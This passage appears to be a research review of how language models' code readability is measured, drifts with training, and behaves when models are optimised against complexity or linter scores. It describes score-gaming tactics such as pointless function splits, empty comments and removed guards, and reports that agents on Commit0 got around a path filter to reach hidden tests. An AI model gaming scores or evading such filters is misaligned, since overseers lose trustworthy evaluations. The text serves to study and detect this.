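The averages may differ because Radon scores only functions, so a short script with no functions has no score. If one calculation skipped such scripts and the other counted them as zero, the averages would differ most for models that often write them. The function counts fit this pattern. Claude Opus 4, Grok-3-Mini and Kimi-k1.6 averaged fewer than 0.9 functions per easy program, and their complexity figures fall by more than half. DeepSeek-R1, o3 and EXAONE averaged about 1.4, and theirs fall by about 6% or less.

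If this is right, the figure of 7.10 for Claude Opus 4 on hard problems is too low. Across all programs for these problems, correct or not, Claude Opus 4 averages 13.05 and DeepSeek-R1 averages 20.56, which would make DeepSeek-R1's code about 1.6 times as complex as Claude Opus 4's instead of 2.2 times. DeepSeek-R1's correct programs are still about 54% longer in source lines, a measure that doesn't depend on how the code is divided into functions.

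The models also solved different sets of hard problems. Mistral-Large's programs look nearly as simple as Claude Opus 4's, but a weaker model may solve only the easier problems within the hard group. Huang and colleagues also warn that averages for less accurate models rest on fewer programs and may be unstable. Comparing models only on problems they all solved would remove much of the difference in difficulty, and anyone could do this because the submissions are public. The submissions might also include pairs such as an instruction-tuned model and its reasoning version, which the published tables can't show because they list only one model per organisation.

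Linter counts vary even more than complexity. OpenReasoning-Nemotron's correct programs on hard problems averaged 44 Pylint warnings, compared with 0.25 for DeepSeek-R1's. OpenReasoning-Nemotron's average is nearly one warning per source line, which suggests a single repeated layout habit, such as an unusual indentation width, that a reader might hardly notice.

#### Short exercises

On LiveCodeBench, models that solved more problems generally wrote longer, more complex programs with more comments. Huang and colleagues repeated the analysis with 29 of the models on HumanEval, an older set of short Python exercises. The association was weaker there, and the more accurate models tended to have fewer linter findings and higher maintainability scores.

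If training for correctness made models pad everything they write, short exercises should show it too. The weaker association fits better with the explanation that hard problems need more code and that failed attempts often leave some of it out. But HumanEval has been public since 2021, so models may partly reproduce solutions they saw in training.

### Comparisons with human code

In *code_transformed*, Xu and colleagues, who work at universities and public research institutes, compared programs written by eleven models with programs written by people for 200 Codeforces problems. The human programs were accepted submissions from before 2020, so language models had little influence on them. Each model wrote 32 programs per problem in Python and in C or C++.

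Whether the models wrote more complex code than humans depends on the language. In Python, human programs had an average cyclomatic complexity of 2.64, and the models' averages ranged from 4.16 to 11.64. In C and C++, human programs averaged 12.62, and ten of the eleven models wrote simpler code.

People are unlikely to write such simple Python and such complex C++ for the same problems. A C++ program needs at least one function, but a Python contest solution can be a script with no functions. If the complexity tool ignores code outside functions, as Radon does, many human Python programs would score close to zero no matter how many branches they had.

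Another result in the paper fits this explanation. When the researchers gave Qwen3-32B an accepted human solution to revise, the complexity of its Python code fell from 6.27 to 2.64, while its length fell only from 21.6 to 17.4 lines. The model may have kept the human author's script format. Until someone rules this out, the Python figures are poor evidence that models write more tangled code than people do.

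The maintainability comparison is also unclear. Xu and colleagues write that human Python code had the second-lowest maintainability, but in their detailed results four of the eleven models score lower. Contest submissions are a low standard in any case, because people write them quickly and rarely have to maintain them.

More recent human code has a different problem, which is that models may have influenced it. In Python repositories linked to research papers, the share of function names in snake_case, which most models tend to use, rose from 40.7% in early 2023 to 49.8% in the third quarter of 2025. Some naming trends began before language models were common, so models may have only accelerated them. But a researcher who uses current repositories as a human baseline may be comparing models partly with a style that came from models.

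### Related models and successive releases

Two models from the same company probably have more in common than two from different companies, so their differences are somewhat easier to interpret. Xu and colleagues include one such pair, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to train R1 to reason before it answers.

| Average per program | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
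| Python: cyclomatic complexity | 4.16 | 5.63 |
| Python: source lines | 27.7 | 33.2 |
| Python: maintainability index | 63.3 | 56.6 |
| C/C++: cyclomatic complexity | 10.4 | 12.1 |
| C/C++: source lines | 42.5 | 48.3 |

R1's code is longer and more complex in both languages, as one would expect if reinforcement learning had made it harder to read. Both models received the same problems and prompt. But the researchers don't appear to have removed failed programs, and R1 may have solved more of the hard problems. V3 is also a finished chat model, not the checkpoint from which R1's reinforcement learning began, so other differences in training could explain the result. Rerunning the tests and keeping only the problems both models solved would show how much of the gap remains.

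Sabra, Schmitt and Tyler (2025), in *Assessing the Quality and Security of AI-Generated Code*, compared two successive Claude models and three others on 4,442 Java tasks. They used identical prompts and a temperature of zero. Dividing their totals by the number of tasks or functions gives:

| Model | Tests passed | Lines per task | Functions per task | Decision points per task | Cognitive complexity per function | Comment share |
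|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 77.0% | 83.5 | 10.4 | 8.0 | 1.03 | 5.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 72.5% | 64.9 | 6.2 | 6.3 | 1.54 | 16.4% |
| GPT-4o | 69.7% | 47.3 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 1.09 | 4.4% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 61.5% | 44.3 | 5.1 | 3.4 | 0.92 | 7.3% |
| OpenCoder-8B | 60.4% | 27.1 | 1.9 | 2.4 | 1.67 | 9.9% |

Sabra and colleagues conclude that newer models don't consistently write shorter or simpler code. The two Claude models show why a single score would be misleading. Sonnet 4 wrote 29% more lines than its predecessor, with more decision points and about a third as many comment lines. But it also divided the code into many more functions, which were simpler on average. Some readers would find the result easier to follow and others harder. We can't tell from the counts whether the loss of comments was a side effect of training or whether Anthropic wanted fewer comments.

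These totals include programs that failed their tests, and the researchers ran tests on only two of the three benchmarks. All three authors work at Sonar, which sells SonarQube, the code checker they used, and the paper recommends tools of this kind. This commercial interest matters little for counts of lines and functions, but more for claims about defects.

For example, the paper's figure for issues "per passing task" doesn't measure the quality of the passing programs. It divides the issues in all of a model's programs, including failures, by an estimate of how many passed. The figure is 1.45 for OpenCoder-8B and 2.11 for Claude Sonnet 4, and the paper suggests that smaller models sometimes write cleaner code for the tasks they pass. But Sonnet 4 has fewer issues per thousand lines, 19.5 compared with 32.5 for OpenCoder-8B.

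Orlanski and colleagues provide longer series of releases from two companies, tested with the plain prompt.

| Model | Erosion index | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.76 | 0.48 |
| GPT 5.2 Codex | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| GPT 5.3 Codex | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| GPT 5.4 | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| GPT 5.5 | 0.49 | 0.32 |

Both scores got slightly worse across the Claude releases and much better across the GPT releases. Newer models from both companies have probably had more training on test rewards, though neither company documents this in enough detail to check. If so, the scores didn't consistently improve or worsen with the extra training. The training could still have made the GPT code worse if another change by OpenAI more than offset the effect.

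### Why maintainers reject code that passes tests

In a study from March 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, asked maintainers whether they would accept model-written patches. Four active maintainers of three open-source Python projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 patches by five models. Of these, 265 had passed the automated tests in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports and feature requests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch, though they might sometimes have guessed.

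The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already merged, and accepted 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model whose patches were accepted 34% of the time scored 50%. Patches that failed the tests counted as rejected. On average, the adjusted acceptance rates were 24.2 percentage points below the test scores, and the unadjusted rates were 34.9 points below.

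Together, the two gaps imply that about 58% of the models' patches passed the tests and that maintainers would have merged about 23%. The gap is well established, but its exact size is uncertain because the adjustment depends on 47 reviews. A 95% interval for the 68% runs from about 55% to 81%, which would put the adjusted gap between about 16 and 30 points.

#### Bugs and code quality

Maintainers also rejected patches for reasons other than readability, so the gap doesn't measure unreadable code. They gave one main reason for each rejection, categorized as failure of the patch's core function, damage to other code, or poor code quality. Poor quality includes verbosity but also departures from a project's own standards, so a patch can be easy to understand and still be rejected for quality.

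METR describes how the mix of reasons changed between models:

- Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed far more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more patches that passed the tests without properly fixing the problem.
- Claude Opus 4 was accepted little more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many of its patches moved from failing the tests to having only quality problems.
- Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Opus 4 mainly in code quality.
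- GPT-5 was much weaker on code quality than the Anthropic models.

A rise in the number of quality rejections, like the one for Opus 4, doesn't show that a model's style got worse. If maintainers reject a third of test-passing patches for quality alone, a model that passes the tests on 45 issues out of 100 will get 15 such rejections, and one that passes on 60 will get 20, even if both write in the same style. A better measure is the share of test-passing patches that maintainers reject for quality.

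#### The trend over time

Acceptance rates rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores, with a standard error of 5.5 points, so the difference isn't significant at the usual 5% level. It also depends on which models are in the sample. When METR kept only models that were the best available at their release, which removed GPT-5, the difference fell to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, the trend was reversed.

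Four of the five models came from Anthropic. METR says it chose them because Anthropic's models had led this benchmark for most of its history. The results are therefore less informative about other companies' models, and GPT-5's poor performance on quality suggests that the choice of models matters. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is also about a year old.

The models had one attempt at each issue and couldn't respond to comments, which human contributors normally can. METR thinks better prompts or feedback could solve many of the quality problems, and doesn't claim that the models are incapable of writing acceptable patches. The maintainers also recorded how long each review took. Comparing those times between models, for working patches of similar size, would measure comprehension better than the merge decisions do.

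### When agents extend their own code

The scores from Orlanski and colleagues come from SlopCodeBench, a benchmark in which an agent builds a program and then repeatedly extends it. The benchmark has 36 problems divided into 196 stages. At each stage the agent receives new requirements and its own earlier code, but not its earlier conversation or the tests. In one problem, the agent starts with a tool that searches Python files for text, then has to add support for other languages, searches based on code structure, and automatic fixes. An agent that designs its first version only for Python files has to rewrite much of it later.

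None of the 15 models solved a whole problem. GPT 5.5 did best, passing every test at 14.8% of the stages. The erosion index rose in 77% of runs and verbosity in 75.5%. The average number of highly complex functions per program grew from 3.6 to 23.7.

On one problem, Claude Opus 4.7's main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight stages, and its cyclomatic complexity rose sevenfold. The first version used a standard library to read command-line options. Later the model replaced it with a hand-written loop that repeated the same pair of branches for each of seven options instead of moving them into a helper function. Such copying was typical. Duplicated code grew by 96% over the course of a problem, while the density of other wasteful patterns hardly changed.

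The model's weights stay the same throughout, so this is decay of a codebase, not readability drift. Some of the added complexity is also legitimate, because the final program has to do more than the first.

Orlanski and colleagues measured 473 human-maintained Python repositories to see how much growth is normal. The repositories' average erosion index was 0.34, half the agents' 0.68, and erosion rose over time in 53% of them. Erosion grew by 0.0264 per stage in the agents' programs and by a median of 0.0053 between sampled commits in the repositories. The rates are hard to compare, because a stage always adds new requirements while a commit may change only a few lines. The repositories also include mature projects that many people have reviewed.

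The prompt that warned against wasteful patterns lowered erosion and verbosity from the start, but in most cases both still rose as the agents kept working. A model's average score therefore combines the quality of its first version with the rate at which later changes make the code worse, and the two may have different causes. The prompt also reduced the share of stages that GPT 5.5 solved completely, from 14.8% to 9.2%.

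Researchers with access to training checkpoints could study drift by running an early and a late checkpoint on the same SlopCodeBench problems. A difference at the first stage would show how training changed the way the model writes new code. To compare how well the checkpoints extend code, both should also start from the same existing program, since otherwise the quality of each checkpoint's own first version would affect the result.

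### What released models can and cannot show

Comparisons of released models can disprove a general claim even when they can't identify a cause. GPT 5.5 had the highest complete-solution rate of the 15 models on SlopCodeBench and the lowest erosion and verbosity. Passing more tests therefore doesn't require more eroded or verbose code, and a developer who sees readability fall during training doesn't have to accept the decline to get correct code. Correct LiveCodeBench programs support the same conclusion, because the tests accept both heavily commented code and code with no comments.

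The comparisons can't show whether test rewards cause drift. R1's code was more complex than V3's, but the GPT series improved and the Claude results were mixed, so the conclusion depends on which company's models are compared. Adding more companies wouldn't settle the question, because a company that changes its rewards usually changes other things too.

Released models are more useful for deciding what to measure. The results for the Claude models are a reason to record comments and function counts separately from complexity, and the odd Python scores are a reason to check how a tool handles code outside functions. Released models also help put the size of a training effect in context. A 1.5-point rise in complexity on matched tasks, for example, would be about as large as the gap between V3 and R1 in Python. None of these studies tested how well people understood the code, so it is still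 unknown whether a gap of that size slows readers down.

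## What happens to the scores when models are optimised against them

A team that sees its model's code getting more complex might add a complexity score to the training reward, or show the model its scores as it works. Either step can weaken the link between the score and how hard people find the code to read. In ordinary code the two rise together partly because hard tasks need both more branches and more thought. A model can't make the task easier, so it has to lower its score by changing the program, and the easiest change that does this may not make the code easier to read.

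Suppose the reward is 1 for passing the tests, minus 0.01 for each point of cyclomatic complexity in the program's most complex function. A model has written a working function with a complexity of 13. Simplifying the logic to remove four branches would gain 0.04, but if this breaks the program 5% of the time, the failures would reduce the average reward by 0.05. Splitting the function into two, each with a complexity of 7, would gain 0.06 and might break the program only 1% of the time, reducing the average reward by 0.01. Training would therefore favour splitting the function over simplifying it, even though splitting keeps all twelve branches.

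### Ways to improve a score without helping a reader

Splitting a function can make the code easier or harder to read. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, reviewers easily found a mistake in a helper function called "check". Two halves called "part_one" and "part_two" that pass six variables between them would probably be harder to follow than the original function. A complexity score can be the same for both kinds of split.

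Even empty comments can raise the maintainability index. Adding four lines with only a comment sign to the plain version of `count_votes` would raise its index from 67.7 to about 96.

A model can also move branches into data. A chain of twelve tests that sets a delivery price for each country has a complexity of 13. Looking up the price in a table of countries reduces that to 1, and most readers would prefer it. But packing a program's decisions into a table of unexplained numbers lowers the score just as much, and the reader then has to decode the table. Wang and Barr tested a small example, a day-of-the-week program with its month offsets hidden in a string.

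Deleting code improves most scores, even when the program needs that code. Kadam cites a case in which effectively empty output got a maintainability index of 100% and no warnings about poor design. Removing a necessary guard lowers complexity as much as removing a redundant one. In another study that Kadam cites, adding a static-analysis check to repeated revision raised the rate of hidden security losses from 12.5% to 20.8%, because the rules didn't detect the removal of defensive code.

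Using a language model as the judge doesn't solve the problem. Kadam cites an experiment in which every judge's scores changed after superficial edits, such as renaming variables or adding comments.

### Showing agents their complexity scores

Chapados and colleagues tested how coding agents respond to measurements of their own code. They used four models (Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna, and the Flash versions of DeepSeek V4.1 and GLM-5.3) and three benchmarks. One was SlopCodeBench, where agents keep extending their own programs. In Commit0 they rebuild Python libraries from specifications, and in SWE-EVO they update published projects to the next release. Each model worked under five conditions:

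- no message;
- a reminder with general advice on writing maintainable code;
- the reminder and a list of changed functions with a cyclomatic complexity above 6;
- the reminder and a list of changed functions containing lines that the agent's own tests didn't run;
- the reminder and both lists.

Agents in the last four conditions received their message after each turn in which they changed code. The reminder encouraged two of the changes described above, extracting helper functions and replacing repeated branches with lookup tables, but warned against the worst kind of helper, the arbitrary one-line wrapper.

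Compared with the reminder alone, complexity feedback lowered the erosion index for all four models on Commit0 and SlopCodeBench, and every interval excluded zero. On SWE-EVO, where most of the code existed before the agents started, the index fell by only 0.003 to 0.011, and the interval excluded zero for two models.

Some of this fall follows from how the researchers defined the target. The erosion index counts only functions above 10, so it is 0 if every function meets the limit of 6. On SlopCodeBench, agents with complexity feedback brought 94% to 97% of the flagged functions within the limit. The reminder didn't mention the limit, so stating it without any measurements might have had some of the same effect.

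#### The inlining audit

To see how much of the fall came from splitting functions, Chapados and colleagues recalculated the index as if every function called from only one place were written inside its caller. This is called *inlining*. Inlining the earlier example would rejoin the two halves and restore the complexity of 13. They did this for programs from both conditions and also counted all the branches.

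| Benchmark and model | Erosion with reminder only | Change with complexity feedback | Change after inlining | Change in number of branches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commit0: DeepSeek | 0.251 | −0.134 | −0.023 | +1% |
| Commit0: GLM | 0.231 | −0.124 | −0.029 | 0% |
| Commit0: Haiku | 0.122 | −0.065 | −0.011 | +4% |
| Commit0: Luna | 0.311 | −0.268 | −0.075 | −16% |
| SlopCodeBench: DeepSeek | 0.430 | −0.424 | −0.044 | −16% |
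| SlopCodeBench: GLM | 0.530 | −0.527 | −0.076 | −16% |
| SlopCodeBench: Haiku | 0.046 | −0.043 | −0.029 | −4% |
| SlopCodeBench: Luna | 0.696 | −0.692 | −0.063 | −14% |

The table covers the runs with complexity feedback alone. When the runs that also had coverage feedback are included, 3% to 46% of the difference in erosion on Commit0 remained after inlining. On SlopCodeBench, 8% to 18% remained for DeepSeek, GLM and Luna. More remained for Haiku, but its programs had almost no erosion to begin with.

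Most of the improvement therefore came from how the agents divided their code. Some of those divisions may well have helped, because inlining undoes good splits as well as pointless ones. Chapados and colleagues judged that 17 of the 20 largest reductions in the DeepSeek and GLM runs had divided the code into named, testable concepts. The largest reductions may not be typical, though, and a researcher's judgement that a split makes sense doesn't show that readers understand the code faster.

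The branch counts are better evidence of simpler logic. They fell by about 15% for three models on SlopCodeBench. The same models' verbosity scores also improved there, although the agents never saw those scores. On Commit0, DeepSeek and GLM halved their erosion, but their branch counts almost didn't change.

Coverage feedback alone raised erosion on SlopCodeBench by an average of 0.057. Agents that were trying to improve one score made another one worse.

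#### The effect on correctness

Chapados and colleagues found no clear change in correctness. With complexity feedback alone, the average share of hidden tests passed rose by 1.0 percentage point on Commit0 and 0.3 on SlopCodeBench. With both kinds of feedback, it rose by 3.1 points on Commit0 and fell by 1.7 on SlopCodeBench. All four intervals included zero, although the one for the 1.7-point fall only just did.

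In a different statistical model, fitted to the results from all four models together, the estimated odds of passing a SlopCodeBench test were 0.82 times as high with the combined feedback as with the reminder (interval 0.70 to 0.96). That would lower a pass rate of 74% to roughly 70%. The pass rate also fell in the earlier analyses that filled in missing results, so it remains plausible that the combined feedback slightly reduces it.

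The experiment changed what agents read while they worked, not their weights, and nobody tested whether people understood the resulting programs better. Training on the same score could have different effects. It would reinforce any splitting of code that lowered the score, and it would not discourage pointless wrappers unless the reward penalised them.

### Static analysis as feedback and as a reward

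Kadam's review covers 124 studies that tried to improve code quality through training. Only 15 measured a quality that the training didn't target, and about a fifth used any human evaluation. One of the reviewed methods, REAL, rewards a model for writing code that passes tests and satisfies program-analysis tools. Its developers found that rewarding quality alone led the model to write empty code or comments. They added the tests to prevent this, but evaluated the trained model with the same analysis tools that had supplied its reward.

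People may still reject code that passes an analysis tool. Kadam cites a user study in which reviewers rejected 55% of the revisions that had passed CodeQL, a code checker.

Kadam also ran new experiments with measurements that the models weren't optimising. In one, four models received reports from three analysis tools and revised their code, keeping a revision only if it passed the public tests and reduced the number of findings. Kadam compared this with generating four programs and choosing one that passed the public tests and had few findings, with the same limit on model calls.

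The revised programs had about half as many maintainability issues per 1,000 lines as those chosen from several attempts. But a language-model judge rated the revised programs lower for all four models, by 0.17 to 0.54 points on a five-point scale. Cognitive complexity fell for two models and rose for the other two. The judge still rated the revised programs higher than a single unrevised attempt for three of the four models.

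Kadam and a colleague also rated a sample of programs without knowing which technique had produced them. Across 440 programs, those with more maintainability issues tended to get lower ratings from Kadam, with a rank correlation of −0.81. But halving the number of issues through revision didn't improve the human ratings, which were 0.14 points lower than for the chosen programs, with a margin of error of about 0.26. The strong correlation across varied programs therefore didn't mean that reducing the issue count would improve a program.

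#### Training on tests and analyser findings together

In another experiment, Kadam used reinforcement learning to train two versions of Google's Gemma 4, rewarding programs that passed the tests with no analyser findings. The table compares each model before and after training. In both cases, Kadam drew four programs and chose one as described above.

| | Gemma 31B, before | Gemma 31B, after | Gemma 26B, before | Gemma 26B, after |
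|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maintainability issues per 1,000 lines | 19.23 | 12.93 | 20.65 | 13.96 |
| Cognitive complexity per function | 8.86 | 8.39 | 9.91 | 9.37 |
| Judge's rating out of 5 | 4.48 | 4.51 | 4.27 | 4.44 |
| Pass rate on HumanEval+ | 94.0% | 88.3% | 86.4% | 92.9% |

Issues fell by about a third in both models, while the other quality measures barely changed. The changes in cognitive complexity were within the margin of error, and only the smaller model's rating rose by more than the margin of error. Human ratings rose by 0.07 points, within the margin of error of 0.26. Those ratings probably cover only about 20 programs from the trained models, so a modest improvement or decline is still possible.

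The training didn't produce the empty programs that REAL's developers saw with a quality-only reward. Its effect on correctness is unclear. The pass rate on HumanEval+, which is HumanEval with extra tests, fell for one model and rose for the other. Neither model's pass rate changed significantly on programming contests held after the models' training data ended.

There are two reasons to treat the issue counts with caution. SonarQube, which counted the issues, isn't fully independent of the analysers that supplied the reward, because it also imports their reports. Kadam also scored every program for readability, including those that failed their tests, so short broken programs could have made the averages look better. Scoring only the tasks that a model solved both before and after training would remove the second problem.

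#### Other uses of static scores in rewards

Aghadavoodi Jolfaei, Maninger and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Adaptable Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation with Dense Rewards*, included a linter in a reward with several parts. In simplified form, the reward at each token is

R = λ₁ · syntax + λ₂ · linter + λ₃ · closeness to the starting model + λ₄ · task results,

where each λ sets the weight of one part. When the linter finds a problem, the penalty applies to the tokens that caused it. Test results apply equally to all the code tokens, because a failed test doesn't identify the faulty line.

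After training, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's pass rate on MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, rose from 46.0% to 65.3%. On 80 robot-control tasks, the number of programs that stopped with a Python error fell from 77 to 11. These results measure correctness and whether the programs ran, not readability. Aghadavoodi Jolfaei and colleagues say that separating the effects of the reward's components needs further work, so the contribution of its linter term is unknown. A second run without that term, scored for readability by other means, would help to measure it.

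Static scores can also be part of a reward without giving the model a reason to change them. In *CVeDRL*, Shi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write unit tests for existing code. They combined the code's Halstead difficulty and maintainability index into a difficulty D between 0 and 1, and multiplied the reward for successful tests by 1 + D. The model got a larger reward for testing difficult code, but it couldn't change D because it didn't write the code under test. The weights can still be wrong. For example, the formula gives the plain version of `count_votes` a higher difficulty than the guarded one, because the guarded version's docstring raises its maintainability index.

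### Training a separate translator

Another option is to leave readability out of the reward and have a second model rewrite the finished answer. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) proposes this in response to the loss of accuracy that Kirchner and colleagues saw when they trained one model to be both correct and easy to check.

Kim and Lee first train a *solver* only to get correct answers, then stop changing it. A *translator* learns to rewrite the solver's solutions so that a smaller model, the *verifier*, rates them as convincing. The translator receives a penalty if its final answer differs from the solver's. It also learns to write convincing solutions with wrong answers, and the verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.

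Kim and Lee tested the method on school mathematics, not code. On 1,024 problems, the solver was right 57.0% of the time and the translated solutions 56.9%. A single model trained by a method similar to Kirchner and colleagues' was right only 22.3% of the time. That model couldn't reason before writing its solution, which Kim and Lee say may also have lowered its accuracy. They noticed that translations generally became shorter and more structured, but didn't test whether people could check them more easily.

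For code, the translator would rewrite a working program in a more readable form. The rewritten program would have to behave like the original on every input, which is much harder to confirm than a matching final answer in mathematics. Vitale and colleagues found that models often changed a program's behaviour when they tried to make it more readable, which suggests that this would be a problem in practice.

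A company would also have to decide which version to run. If it runs the original, reviewers could approve a translation that silently fixes a bug still present in the original. If it runs the translation, it needs to test the program again. In either case, the translator would be trained to win the verifier's approval, which is another score that might stop tracking what people understand. A team studying drift should score both versions, because a good translator could hide a decline in the readability of the solver's code.

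### Keeping a monitor useful

Monitoring requires some scores that aren't used in the reward, in messages to the model or in choosing between its answers. These scores should also measure something different from the training score. If the reward penalises functions with a complexity above 6, the erosion index isn't independent evidence, and neither is a second linter that applies the same rules. The total number of branches, a frozen model's surprisal at variable names, and reading times would be more informative.

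Developers can also optimise against a held-out score without training on it. If a team trains 20 models that differ only by chance and keeps the one with the best score, that model will look about 1.9 standard deviations better than average. The team should use one set of scores to choose a model and another to evaluate it.

The agents must not have access to the held-out material either. On Commit0, agents routinely got around a filter that blocked certain words in file paths by assembling the paths from pieces. Chapados and colleagues excluded 36 runs in which agents had reached hidden tests or finished library code. Operating-system-level isolation blocked every attempt on the other two benchmarks.

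When a score improves, the team should find out which changes in the code caused it.

| Score that improved | Check | Reason for concern |
|---|---|---|
| Erosion index or largest function | Inline functions called from one place and count all branches | The gain disappears and the number of branches is unchanged |
| Maintainability index | Recalculate it without comments and docstrings | The gain disappears |
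| Cyclomatic complexity | Look for new tables and rerun the tests on unusual inputs | Unexplained values have replaced branches, or needed guards are missing |
| Findings per 100 lines | Compare the raw number of findings and the number of lines | The code is longer but has as many findings |
| A judge's rating | Ask for a new rating with the comments removed | The gain depends on comments that add no information |

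These checks can give false alarms, because helper functions, comments and tables often do make code easier to read, so someone should read a sample of the changed programs. A random sample shows typical changes better, but the programs whose scores improved most may reveal new ways of gaming the score sooner.

The team also has to repeat its calibration with human readers whenever it changes the reward, the feedback or the way it selects programs. Suppose that, before a change, each extra point of cognitive complexity predicted 2% more reading time. If training lowers complexity by five points per program, the old calibration predicts that people will read the code about 10% faster. If new readers are only 1% faster, the team can no longer use that calibration to convert changes in the score into reading time. It should also check how many faulty programs those readers accept, since bugs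 may be easier to miss in code that is quicker to read.
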